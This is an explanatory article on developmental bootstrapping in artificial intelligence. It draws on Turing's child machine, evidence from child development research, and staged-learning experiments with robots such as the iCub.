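# Developmental bootstrapping: building artificial minds in stages, from simple skills to self-improvement

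## What does it mean for a machine to develop in stages?

Developmental bootstrapping is learning in which early skills make later, harder skills learnable. An infant who can hold its gaze on a toy can learn to reach for it, and an infant who can reach can learn to grasp. Researchers apply this idea to machines by giving a robot or program a few simple abilities and letting it build the rest on them. The name comes from the expression about pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps. Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, note that computer engineers had already borrowed it for the startup process in which a small loader reads in a larger program, which reads in a still larger one. Some writers make the stronger claim that a system should learn to alter its own ways of learning and reasoning only once it is mature.

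### Turing's child machine

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed developing a machine's mind in stages, by writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The same paper introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Turing (1950) doubted that a good player would need more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate would need some fifty years to write that much, if they discarded nothing. He suggested educating a child program because he wanted a quicker method.

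Turing held that an adult mind comes from three things: its initial state at birth, its education, and its experience outside education. The programmer has to write only the initial state. Turing hoped this would be a small job because he supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected the teaching to take about as much work as bringing up a human child. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimates that work at less than one percent of the labour of programming an adult mind directly.

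Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right on the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then redesign it and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He thought it should be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can choose a mutation to fix it.

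Turing began with reward and punishment. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He had taught one such machine a few things, though he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. If the teacher has no other means of communication, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. Rewards and punishments would teach the machine to obey the language, which would then carry most of the instruction. This is a small case of bootstrapping, because one early skill,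 obeying orders, makes much of the later teaching easier.

Turing's paper, however, describes a starting state and a course of education without implying that a mind passes through stages that differ in kind. The idea of stages came to the field from developmental psychology, especially Jean Piaget's account of childhood. Turing was also unsure whether a childlike beginning was best. Researchers could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or they could give the machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought they should try both.

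Researchers still return to Turing's question about simulating a child's mind. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) opens with it and argues for systems that work out how and why the world changes, whereas most current systems only predict what comes next. Today's large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, only partly fit Turing's picture. They learn most of what they can do, but *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) points out that they acquire broad abilities first and receive most of their training in conduct afterwards. Proposals for "model raising" would combine the two from the start.

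### The basic terms

A competence is something a system can reliably do, such as reaching for an object or checking an answer. Stefik and Price use a similar definition, but add that the system needs the physical means as well as the knowledge. They divide competences into those that are innate, those that an individual develops through its own experience, and those that it learns from others through teaching, imitation or reading. These categories match Turing's initial state, other experience and education fairly well. Stefik and Price also point out that, unlike children, machines can gain competences without developing them, because engineers can copy one machine's memory into another. So even if the first machine of some kind had to develop slowly, later ones would not.

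A stage is a period of learning that has its own abilities and limits and differs in kind from the periods before and after it. An infant that gets steadily better at following objects with its eyes remains in the same stage. When it begins to handle the objects, it may have entered a new one.

A curriculum is the order in which a learner receives tasks or data, whoever sets that order. It usually runs from easy to hard. According to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), such a curriculum needs a way to measure how difficult each example is and a scheduler that arranges the examples by difficulty.

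A maturational constraint is a limit on senses, movement or memory that loosens as the learner develops. Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*, applied such limits to the iCub, a humanoid robot. They kept its neck still until it could direct its eyes well enough, and its arms still until its control of gaze had passed a threshold. They did not have to sort lessons by difficulty, because a robot that can move only its eyes can learn only about its eyes. Unlike a curriculum, which controls what reaches the learner, a maturational constraint limits the learner itself. Either may produce stages, and a learner may also pass through stages without either.

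In self-directed learning, the system chooses what to practise or study next. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, analyse a version called autocurriculum, in which a language model's own performance determines which problems it trains on. They prove that a model learning from worked demonstrations in this way can need exponentially fewer of them than a model trained without such selection, because the teacher's effort goes to the problems the model still struggles with. The proof makes no assumption about how hard the problems are, so the gain comes from choosing problems well and does not depend on going from easy to hard.

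### What a system can change in itself

Learning can change a learner in different ways. A program that writes software changes its knowledge when it records that a library has renamed a function. It changes its skills when practice enables it to find a kind of bug it used to miss. It changes its learning procedure when it changes how it learns from experience, for instance by studying its near misses instead of its worst failures. It changes its architecture or code when it rewrites the software that runs it, or adds a second model to check the first one's work.

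Deep self-modification means that a system changes how it learns or reasons, or changes its own architecture or code. Changing a single line of its learning rule would count, but changing its knowledge or skills would not, even if it learned all of chemistry.

Turing's paper contains a borderline case. His machine would follow rules about method, such as dropping a method once another has proved quicker, and he thought it might produce some of these rules itself, by induction from experience. Doing so would change how the machine reasons, so the change is deep, if modest. But Turing also held that the basic rules of operation never change. Learning changes lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

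Present-day systems raise the same difficulty. The survey by Gao and colleagues covers agents, which are language models that act through software tools, and lists the parts that an agent may alter: the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them. These parts do not line up with the four kinds of change. A new entry in memory may be a fact about a customer or an instruction to check every answer twice, and retraining the model may affect what it knows, how it reasons or both. To tell whether a change is deep one has to look at what it does, since its location in the system does not settle the matter. Gao and colleagues write the whole process as

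Π<sub>j+1</sub> = f(Π<sub>j</sub>, τ<sub>j</sub>, r<sub>j</sub>)

where Π<sub>j</sub> is the agent after j rounds, τ<sub>j</sub> the record of what it did, r<sub>j</sub> the feedback it received, and f the rule that turns all this into the next version. An agent could replace every part of Π, architecture included, while f stayed exactly as its designers wrote it. Recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next, therefore takes more than a long run of changes. The changes have to improve the making of changes, either because they alter f or because f draws on the agent's own abilities.

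### Why dividing a task can help

Learning in stages can reduce the number of combinations a robot has to try. Suppose a robot arm has six joints, and each joint can take ten positions. The arm then has 10<sup>6</sup>, or 1,000,000, combinations. If the robot can split the joints into two groups of three and find the right setting for each group separately, it has only 10<sup>3</sup> + 10<sup>3</sup> = 2,000 combinations to try, one five-hundredth of the original number.

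*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will go through half of the 100<sup>10</sup> possibilities on average, which is fifty billion billion. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar needs about fifty tries per dial, or five hundred in total. In both safes the correct setting of one dial does not depend on the others, so the difference comes entirely from the click. A staged learner likewise needs some sign that it has got one part right before it has got the whole right. Without that sign, a task that can be divided into parts is as hard as one that cannot.

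The saving also requires the groups of joints to be independent. Suppose the right setting for the three joints nearest the hand depends on how the three nearest the shoulder are set. The robot must then search 1,000 hand settings for each of the 1,000 shoulder settings, which brings the total back to a million trials. If it went through its two stages anyway, it would still finish after 2,000 trials, but it would have found the best hand setting for a shoulder setting that might be wrong. If the first stage could instead narrow the shoulder down to ten candidates, the total would be 1,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 11,000 trials, which is still a large saving.

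Staging is therefore a bet on how the task divides. Simon offers a reason to think that the bet will often pay. Many systems in nature are what he calls nearly decomposable: their parts interact, but weakly enough that each behaves almost independently in the short run. Systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are, he argues, much rarer. (The figures above should not be read as predictions of learning time. Real learners generalise from one position to its neighbours and seldom have to try every combination.)

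Staged development has had mixed results in robots. Law and colleagues thought it impracticable for the iCub robot to learn to use all fifteen joints involved in looking and reaching at once. With constraints on its learning, it went from random movement to handling objects in less than four hours, although some of the early reaching took place in simulation. They also had to keep the arms and torso from learning at the same time, because it would have been very hard to work out which movement had caused which effect. Having them learn at separate times was enough to solve the interaction problem here.

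Earlier work with a small humanoid learning to swing had found that the robot explored more efficiently when it started with fewer joints free. When Lungarella and Berthouze (2002), in *Adaptivity through alternate freeing and freezing of degrees of freedom*, disturbed the robot from outside, releasing the joints progressively was no longer enough for the best performance. The robot had to alternate between freezing and freeing them, returning at times to the earlier, restricted condition. Berthouze and Lungarella, in *Motor skill acquisition under environmental perturbations*, found the same when they coupled the robot to its environment nonlinearly, so that the effects of its movements were no longer proportional to the movements themselves.

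### Three claims

Writers on developmental bootstrapping tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Staging helps. A learner does better, or gets there sooner, with stages than the same learner would with the same effort and no stages.
- Staging is necessary. Without stages, no learner reaches the ability in question at any practical cost.
- Deep self-modification must wait for maturity, that is, for enough competence to propose useful changes to oneself and to judge their effects.

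Including easier versions of a task in training can greatly reduce the examples or computation needed to learn the full task. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a task that chains k steps together. Each step applies two reshufflings of a list, one given in the input and one hidden, which the learner has to discover. They proved that a learner that sees only full-length chains needs a number of examples, or an amount of computation, that grows exponentially with k. The proof covers a broad class of learners that serves as a standard model of training by gradient descent, the method of small corrections by which neural networks learn. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) that also sees chains of one step, two steps, four steps and so on can learn the task with examples and computation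 that grow only polynomially with k.

Wang and colleagues proved the polynomial result both for training on short chains before long ones and for training on all lengths mixed together from the start. The network needs the easy examples, but it doesn't need to see them first, so the result doesn't prove that machines must learn in stages.

Whether order helps at all depends on the learner. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports experiments in which several families of language models received further training on synthetic deduction problems. With the training budget held fixed, ordering the problems from easy to hard had no consistent advantage over a random order. This is evidence against the claim that staging helps these models on these problems. It has little bearing on a robot with a locked neck, and perhaps not much on a network just starting its training, since these models had already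 learned a great deal before the experiment began.

It is harder to show that stages are necessary than to show that they help. If nobody has succeeded without stages, the reason may only be that nobody has yet found the way. A proof like the one by Wang and colleagues does rule out a whole class of methods, but it covers only one artificial task. Where stages are necessary and a staged learner succeeds, the stages have helped. But any number of cases in which stages helped would not rule out other ways to succeed.

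The claim about self-modification is about when a system begins to alter its own methods, which may have nothing to do with the order in which it learned its skills. A language model could learn everything from unsorted text, with no designed stages, and start to revise its own training code only once it was mature. A version of Turing's child machine could follow a carefully staged education and still invent new rules of method from the first lesson. Experiments on locked joints or sorted examples therefore cannot show whether a system should modify itself early or wait. To test that, researchers would give systems of different ability the same means of self-modification and look for a competence threshold, below which the method fails or does harm and above which it works. Hall rejects the "bootstrap fallacy" argument that no machine could improve itself without limit, but he thinks AI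 systems would have to reach the level of research scientists and work as a community before they could do so. A much weaker system might still make one useful change to itself.

The claim that a machine must mature before it can make good changes to itself could also be circular, if maturity simply means the ability to make such changes. To test the claim, researchers need a measure of maturity that does not depend on whether the self-modification succeeded, and they need to record who judged the changes. In Turing's scheme, the experimenter judged every new version of the child machine. With an outside judge like that, even a rather immature system might improve by proposing changes to itself.

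## Do children develop in stages, and what prepares what?

Children's abilities change in kind as they grow, but less uniformly than in the best-known theory of development, that of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980). Piaget proposed that every child's thinking passes through four stages in the same order. He based his account of infancy on close observation of his own three children.

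| Stage | Usual ages | How the child thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Birth to about 2 | Learns by sensing and moving, and gradually comes to search for things that are out of sight |
| Preoperational | About 2 to 7 | Uses words, images and pretend play to stand for things, but judges by appearances and thinks that a taller glass must hold more water |
| Concrete operational | About 7 to 11 | Reasons consistently about real things, and knows that pouring water into another glass does not change the amount |
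| Formal operational | From about 11 or 12 | Reasons about abstract ideas and possibilities |

Piaget thought that children go through the stages at different speeds but always in the same order, because each stage reorganises the abilities of the one before. He also thought that a stage extends across a child's thinking, so a child who begins to reason in a new way about number should soon do the same about weight.

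Piaget explained the changes by two processes, assimilation and accommodation, which Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) summarise in *The Goldilocks Effect*. Children who meet something new try to assimilate it, which means fitting it into what they already know. If it does not fit, they either move on without learning it or accommodate it by building new knowledge structures. A baby who picks up every toy with one hand can assimilate a new rattle. A large ball is too big to hold in one hand, so the baby accommodates by learning to use both. Piaget had no objective measure of either process.

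### Challenges to Piaget

Piaget hid a toy under a cloth while an infant watched. Infants younger than about eight months did not search for it, and he concluded that they did not yet know objects continue to exist out of sight. But searching also requires an infant to plan and carry out a movement. In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published an experiment that required only looking. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then stood a box in its path. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where the box should have blocked it. In the other, the experimenters secretly removed the box and the screen swung through the full half circle, as if it had passed through the box. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, although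 it repeated the movement that had already bored them.

Critics doubt that a long look reveals so much. As Kidd and colleagues explain, infants who have not finished taking in a familiar sight may prefer it to a new one, and here the full swing was the familiar sight. Stefik and Price quote two child psychologists who warn more broadly that toddlers look and act enough like adults to tempt researchers into crediting them with adult thoughts. But infants of about five months also reach in the dark for a toy they saw before the lights went out, which a preference for familiar sights does not explain. Infants probably know something about hidden objects months earlier than Piaget believed, even if they know less than adults do.

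Spelke goes further and argues that infants inherit several systems of core knowledge, which represent objects, other agents, number and space from very early in life. The object system, for example, leads infants to expect that an object will hold together, move along a continuous path and not pass through other objects. Later learning, such as learning the number words, builds on these systems.

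Children's performance is also uneven across tasks. Piaget himself noticed that children who know that rolling out a ball of clay does not change the amount of clay may take another year or more to realize that its weight stays the same, and longer still to realize this about its volume. Experience in one subject can even reverse the usual advantage of age. In 1978 the psychologist Michelene Chi found that child chess players, about ten years old on average, remembered chess positions better than adults who played less well, although the adults remembered more digits. These results would be hard to explain if a single stage governed all of a child's thinking.

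Esther Thelen and Linda Smith questioned whether a sudden change in behaviour requires a sudden change in the mind. Newborns make stepping movements when an adult holds them upright, and most stop after about two months. Earlier researchers attributed this to the maturing brain, but Thelen and her colleagues noticed that the same infants still made much the same movement when they kicked while lying on their backs. Stepping increased when the researchers held infants in water, which supported their legs, and decreased when they added small weights to the legs. The infants' legs had been getting heavier faster than their muscles got stronger, until the infants could no longer lift them. The skill disappeared even though the underlying changes were gradual. According to *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement*, Thelen's work also explained how alternating kicks lead to walking.

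They treated one of Piaget's own findings in the same way. Infants of eight to twelve months who have found a toy several times at one place will often keep reaching there after watching someone hide it at another. Piaget took this as a sign that the infant did not yet think of the toy as separate from the act of finding it. Smith, Thelen and their colleagues found that infants made the mistake less often if someone stood them up before hiding the toy at the new place. A change of posture is unlikely to teach an infant what an object is, but it could weaken a habit of reaching.

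So particular skills can develop in stages, but little remains of the idea that a child's whole mind changes stage at once. Some of a skill's stages depend on earlier ones. To find out which, researchers need evidence about that skill, because a list of ages shows only the order in which the stages appear.

### Weak senses and limited movement

Newborns see badly. Horwood, writing for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, puts their acuity at 20/600 at best, meaning they must be within 20 feet of a detail that a typical adult can see from 600. Horwood gives 20/200 at one year, whereas *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* cites studies that found nearly adult acuity between six and twelve months. At three months, infants are also about fifty times less sensitive to contrast than adults.

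Turkewitz and Kenny (1982), in *Limitations on input as a basis for neural organization and perceptual development*, argued that infants' limited senses help them develop, contrary to the usual view that such limits are handicaps. The senses begin to work one after another, so each can organise itself with less competition from the others. After birth, weak senses reduce the information an infant has to deal with and make it more likely that the sights and sounds it takes in together belong to the same thing. For instance, an infant who can see only what is close is likely to see the face that is talking to it. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe a similar idea about movement. A newborn's muscles tend to act together, which leaves fewer combinations to try, much as locking some of a robot's joints does.

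The nearest evidence for the theory comes from children who were born blind and gained their sight years later through cataract surgery, since nobody can give newborns sharp sight to test it. These children's eyes keep maturing while they are blind, so when they begin to see, their acuity is already better than a newborn's, and their sensitivity to colour becomes normal within days. They skip much of the blurred period, and later have trouble recognising faces, perceiving large patterns of movement, and identifying objects in pictures without colour. *Butterfly effects in perceptual development* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2024) concludes from such cases that early limits are "scaffolds, rather than hurdles".

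However, these children missed years of sight, not just the early blur. Some of their problems may therefore come from missing a critical period, after which the brain can no longer develop certain visual abilities normally. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025), the same research group cannot rule this out, but they prefer their own explanation because it accounts for several problems at once. Neural networks trained on blurred images before sharp ones give it some support. They also mention that early blindness harms the perception of rapid change less than the perception of detail, which fits their explanation badly because the cells they think depend on early blur are also the ones that respond to rapid change.

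People with achromatopsia, a rare eye condition, see only with their rods, the cells that other people use in dim light, so their vision is blurred and colourless from birth. *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy* reports that they did about as well on high-level visual tasks as people with ordinary sight did in dim light. Blurred input can evidently be enough to develop these abilities. These results don't show whether sharp input at the start would do harm, and the evidence for harm still comes mainly from children who had also been blind.

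### Posture and what an infant sees

*The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning* (Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies in which infants aged from one month to two years wore small cameras in their hats at home. Infants under three months had faces in view for an average of 15 minutes per hour of recording, mostly from close up and from the front. By the age of one, this had fallen to six minutes. Yet *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* notes that people appear in the recordings of newborns and two-year-olds at the same rate. The older children saw hands instead of faces, and about 80 percent of the time those hands were doing something with an object.

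Much of this order comes from the infant's own body, because what it can do at each age determines what it sees. A newborn can do little except look at what carers put in front of it, often their own faces. At eight to ten months, infants see cluttered scenes at mealtimes, but a few objects, such as spoons and bottles, appear repeatedly, and their names are among the first nouns that children learn. Toddlers pick objects up. Because their arms are short, the object fills much of their view and hides the clutter behind it, often for about four seconds, and adults tend to name it while the child is looking. Smith and colleagues call this sequence a curriculum, although nobody plans it.

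Missing an early part of this curriculum may have lasting effects. Smith and colleagues estimate that a baby who is awake for twelve hours a day sees about 270 hours of faces in its first three months. Infants born with dense cataracts miss those hours, even if surgeons remove the cataracts at four to six months. Many of their visual abilities develop normally, but they have permanent difficulty with the spacing of features in a face. Other people become good at this only during childhood, so the damage shows up years after its cause, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. Smith and colleagues suggest that these infants never catch up because by the time they can see, they are too active and curious to spend hours looking at faces close up.

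The missing experience may be early sight of any patterned scene, rather than of faces in particular. Monkeys raised without seeing a face could still tell faces apart. Smith and colleagues leave open whether it matters that faces come first and objects later.

Learning to walk changes an infant's view again. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that crawling infants see mainly the floor in front of their hands, while walking infants can see the whole room. At 13 months, walkers carried objects 43 times an hour and crawlers only six times. Walkers also brought more of these objects to their mothers. Mothers responded with suggestions such as "Read the book" more often when an infant brought them an object than when the infant only held one up.

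Infants who walk early may also differ from other infants in other ways, so this kind of comparison cannot show that walking caused the difference. Chen and Monroy (2026), in *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, describe a randomised experiment that comes closer. Researchers took 30 six-month-olds who could not yet move around by themselves and gave some of them practice in a wheeled walker. These infants became better at telling an object from its mirror image than they had been before, and better than the infants who had no practice. Moving around by themselves helped even though they had not yet learned to crawl.

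### When one skill does not prepare the next

Most infants crawl before they walk, but in experiments described in *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008), what they had learned about slopes while crawling did not carry over to walking. On an adjustable slope, new walkers refused to go down a 36-degree incline on their hands and knees. Moments later, when the experimenters stood them up, they tried to walk down it. Similarly, infants who could move sideways while holding a rail judged gaps in the rail accurately but stepped into 90-centimetre gaps in the floor. Infants took as long to learn to judge such risks in the new posture as they had in the old one.

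Within a posture, infants learn something quite general. Experienced walkers, for example, would walk down some slopes in light shoulder packs but correctly treated the same slopes as risky when the packs were weighted with lead. However, infants had to learn to judge risk afresh for each way of moving. Adolph thinks this is because each posture involves different muscles, a different way of balancing and a different view of the ground, and therefore rejects the older picture of an "orderly march" of motor stages, each leading to the next.

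Some knowledge does carry over from crawling to walking. Chen and Monroy describe a study in which infants had to use landmarks to find their mothers in a large space. Crawlers needed at least twelve weeks of crawling before they could do it consistently, while walkers, most of whom had crawled before, needed only seven weeks of walking. Infants can use what they know about finding their way in any posture, but learning how far they can lean on all fours doesn't help them much on two feet. An early skill seems to prepare a later one to the extent that the two overlap.

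Not every delay does lasting harm. In Tajikistan, many families keep infants for long periods in a traditional cradle, the gahvora, which severely restricts movement. Chen and Monroy report a study of 269 of these infants, who sat, crawled and walked later than World Health Organization standards. By age four to five, Tajik children's motor skills were comparable to those of US children. Unlike the infants with cataracts, they could catch up, perhaps because they still had chances to practise in daily life.

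### Practice and attention

Infants get a great deal of practice at walking. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, found that infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour in free play. The study had 151 participants, some of them still crawling, and the recordings lasted between 15 and 60 minutes, according to Asian News International's *Babies learn to walk after dozens of falls per day*. Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, reports that the average toddler covered 701 metres an hour while moving for only about a third of the time. If infants kept up this rate for six hours, they would take about 14,000 steps and fall about 100 times.

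Infants also walked irregularly, in short bursts along winding paths, often too briefly to settle into a steady gait. This kind of practice may suit a learner who will have to cope with toys, carpets and stairs, though an engineer might have started with straight lines on a flat floor. The study did not compare the two approaches, so it doesn't show that the infants' way is best.

It also helps explain why a skilled crawler would start to walk. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda give figures for 12-month-olds:

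| Average per hour | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steps | 636 | 1,456 |
| Distance | 100 m | 297 m |
| Falls | 17 | 32 |

New walkers fall almost twice as often per hour as crawlers, but the difference disappears once researchers account for how much each group moves. An infant who switches to walking therefore gains speed and a better view almost at once. These gains don't explain the first step, and Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda say nobody knows what prompts it.

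Infants also choose, in a simple way, what to attend to. Kidd and colleagues showed 42 infants, aged seven to eight months, animations of a box that opened repeatedly. Sometimes a toy was inside and sometimes not, with a probability that differed from one animation to the next. Each animation ran until the infant looked away for a full second. The researchers estimated how surprising each event was with a model that learned from the same sequence. If an event has happened c times in n openings, the model gives it a probability of

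p = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

and measures its surprise as −log<sub>2</sub> p, in bits. After ten openings that all revealed the toy, the chance of seeing it again is 11/12, and another appearance carries only 0.13 bits. An empty box has a chance of 1/12 and carries 3.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away from events at either extreme. They were least likely to do so at around 1.25 bits, which corresponds to an event with a probability of about 42 percent.

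The effect was small and only just statistically significant in this experiment, but it was larger in a second one, in which 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy in each. The results suggest that before their first birthday, infants already avoid spending much time on what is fully predictable or hopelessly confusing. They do not show that moderate surprise is best for learning, because Kidd and colleagues measured attention and did not test what the infants learned.

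### Animals born competent and animals born helpless

Many animals don't have a long childhood. A foal can stand and follow its mother within hours of birth, and a newly hatched chick can walk and peck. Biologists call such species precocial, and species with helpless newborns, such as crows and humans, altricial. The philosopher Aaron Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell used this contrast to ask how much designers should build into a robot and how much it should learn.

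They came to apply the distinction to individual competences, because most animals have some of each kind. They call a competence preconfigured if the genes largely determine it, as they do a foal's walking, and meta-configured if it grows out of layers of competences the animal has already acquired (Sloman, 2008, *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*). For meta-configured competences, the genes supply ways of exploring and learning. The animal uses these to gain some first competences, which make possible new experiences from which it can learn more. At the higher layers, the animal may even perceive the world in categories it has developed itself.

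A preconfigured competence is ready when the animal needs it, but it suits the conditions in which the species evolved. Meta-configured competences take time to develop and can go wrong, but they can fit surroundings that no ancestor met, which is why a child can learn to use a touchscreen. These differences are a reason to build the skill into a robot that will do one known job in one known place.

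While a helpless animal is learning, someone has to keep it alive. The psychologist Alison Gopnik sees this protection as the main function of childhood. Any learner has to divide its time between exploring, which may reveal something better, and exploiting what it already knows. Exploring is harder for an animal that must feed and defend itself. Children can explore because adults feed and protect them, and they can use what they learned when they grow up.

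Gopnik compares this to simulated annealing, a method computers use to search for good solutions. The program tries random changes and keeps every improvement. It also accepts a change that makes the solution worse by an amount d with probability e<sup>−d/T</sup>, where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. If d is 1, the program accepts the change 61 percent of the time at a temperature of 2, but less than 1 percent of the time at 0.2. At high temperatures, which Gopnik compares to childhood, the program searches widely, and this helps it escape from solutions that are merely better than their neighbours. As the temperature falls, it shifts to making small improvements.

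Some experiments fit this account. In one, Gopnik and colleagues showed people a machine that lit up when the right blocks were on it. After seeing evidence that it took a combination of blocks, four- and five-year-olds readily applied the same rule to new blocks. Adults tended to keep assuming that a single block was enough, which is usually a sensible assumption. The experiment shows that young learners can be more flexible than adults, but it doesn't show whether they search differently or just have less experience to mislead them.

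### Limits of the analogy

Children are a poor model for a machine that starts with almost nothing. If Spelke is even partly right, infants start with expectations about objects, agents and number, not the mostly blank sheets Turing hoped for. Sloman and Chappell argue that children also inherit ways of learning that suit the world they will grow up in. Evolution produced this inheritance over a very long time. A programmer who copies only the order of a child's lessons into a machine leaves out the inheritance, which is part of what makes the lessons work.

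Children's bodies and brains also mature on a biological timetable. Adolph notes that an infant's weight nearly quadruples and its height doubles in the first two years, and the eyes keep developing even in a child who cannot see. Some of the limits of infancy may therefore be side effects of growth. A newborn's sight may be blurred only because a good retina takes months to develop, although the rest of the brain may since have evolved to use the blur. A robot's camera is sharp from the start, so its designers would have to add the blur deliberately, and they need evidence that it would help a machine.

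Children can also lose abilities as they develop. Dupoux and colleagues mention that six-month-old infants can tell individual monkeys apart by their faces, but that by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost this ability. This specialisation may serve a human child well, but a machine that had to work in many different surroundings might do better to specialise less.

The analogy is weakest for deep self-modification. Adults can improve how they reason, for instance by studying statistics, but they cannot inspect and rewrite the rules by which their neurons learn. The human brain changes most in early childhood, when judgment is weakest, but children neither propose these changes nor decide whether to keep them. Genes and experience drive the process, and natural selection tested it on earlier generations. These early changes are therefore not good evidence against the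 claim that a system should wait for maturity before it changes how it learns.

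## How can a robot be made to learn one stage at a time?

Designers who limit a robot's joints or senses also have to decide when to remove each limit. The roboticists Mark Lee, Qinggang Meng and Fei Chao proposed a general method called Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate in *Staged Competence Learning in Developmental Robotics* (2007). The robot explores under a limit until it stops finding anything new. The limit is then removed, which gives the robot more to explore.

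### Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate

The designers first list the limits they can impose, such as a locked joint or a switched-off touch sensor, and choose an order for removing them. They also give the robot a few simple movements and a drive to repeat any action that has just produced a new sensation. The robot has to learn for itself how its movements relate to what it senses, and it stores what it learns in maps.

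Each map is a flat sheet of small, overlapping circles called fields. A position on one sheet might stand for where a spot of light falls on the camera's image, and a position on another for how far the camera turns. When a field on the first sheet and a field on the second become active together, the robot links them, and it can later use the link to choose a movement. The robot treats all sensations within one field as the same, so smaller fields make it more precise. But if the fields are half as wide, the robot needs about four times as many to cover the same area and has to explore longer to find them.

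The cycle has four steps:

1. The designers start the robot with almost all the limits in place.
2. The robot acts. A new sensation excites its field, and the robot repeats the action that led to the most excited field. Each repetition lowers the excitation until another field takes over. If no field is excited enough, the robot moves at random.
3. The robot adds fields and links to its maps as it goes.
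4. When it has stopped finding new fields, the next limit comes off and the robot returns to step 2.

The signal for the last step has to cover the whole map, because the robot can be familiar with one part of it and not the rest. *Growth of Motor Coordination in Early Robot Learning* (Lee and Meng, 2005) used two such signals. Global excitation is the sum of all the fields' excitation above a minimum level, and when it is very low, the robot moves more randomly. Global familiarity measures how often the robot has visited its fields. When it levels off, the map is saturated, and the robot can move on to a finer one.

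### Learning to reach and look

Meng, Lee and Chao (2007), in *Developmental Learning for Autonomous Robots*, tested the method on an industrial arm that used two joints to sweep just above a table. A sensor at the fingertip could detect objects underneath, but it was off at first. The arm began by swinging between a rest position at its side and a position in front of the "body". As these movements became familiar, it made more random ones, which took it to the edges of its reach. It ignored objects on the table or pushed them out of the way.

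When the arm had almost stopped finding new fields, the touch sensor came on. Contact with an object now interrupted the arm's movement and produced new sensations in the middle of its workspace, so the arm touched the object repeatedly. With several objects, it went from one to the next in a rough cycle.

By trial 100 the arm had found 54 fields along the edge of its reach, about 85 percent of the possible total. It found a few more between trials 300 and 400, after it had run out of new contacts, so its progress had levelled off before the map was full. This did little harm here, but it shows that a robot can stop making discoveries before it has found everything.

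Meng and colleagues point out that neural models of the same kind of coordination typically need about 20,000 rounds of training, whereas their robot arm needed a few hundred trials. But those models also learn differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from learning in stages.

Lee, Hülse and Law describe a similar experiment in *A Developmental Framework for Cumulative Learning Robots*. A camera acting as an eye had to learn saccades, single quick movements that bring something to the centre of view. At first the camera wandered, and in one early attempt it took 15 movements to find its target. Later it took six, because it could use nearby fields that it had already learned, and finally it needed only one. After about 180 attempts, its map had 94 fields and covered much of the image. The camera's behaviour went through three distinct phases as a single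 learning rule filled a single map, although no limit was removed between phases.

The last step was to coordinate the eye and arm. Each already had a nearly complete map, so the robot only had to learn how the two maps corresponded. It could then reach for an object it saw and look at an object it had touched. Lee and colleagues argue that it is logically necessary for the robot to sense the position of its arm before it can use touch to locate an object. The timing of vision is more flexible. Their robot learned to control its arm without seeing it, and infants of about 15 weeks can also reach successfully in the dark.

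### From infant timelines to the iCub

The same research group then tried the approach on the iCub, the humanoid robot whose neck and arms they locked at first. To decide on the order, Law, Lee and colleagues, in *The infant development timeline and its application to robot shaping*, drew on studies of when infants acquire each ability. Control generally spreads from the eyes down through the neck and arms, and from the shoulder out to the hand. Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *From Saccades to Grasping*, released the robot's abilities as follows:

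| Ability | Minutes from start | Similar behaviour in infants |
|---|---:|---|
| Moving the eyes | 0 | Makes a few saccades at 1 month |
| Moving the neck | 20 | Uses the head for larger shifts of gaze at 2 months |
| Moving the arms | 60 | Aims at objects but misses at 1 month |
| Coordinating hand and eye | 90 | Watches its hands at 3 months |
| Grasping at will | 110 | Grasps with the palm at 5 months |
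| Moving the torso | 120 | Turns the upper body at 5 months |

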